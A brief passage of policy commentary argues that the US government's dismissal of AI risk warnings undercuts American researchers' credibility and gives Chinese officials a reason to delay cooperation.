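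American scientists and companies have kept more of their credibility on AI risk than their government has, but the government's position weakens that credibility. When Chinese officials hear American researchers warn of a catastrophe while the American president calls such warnings a hoax, they have an easy reason to wait.
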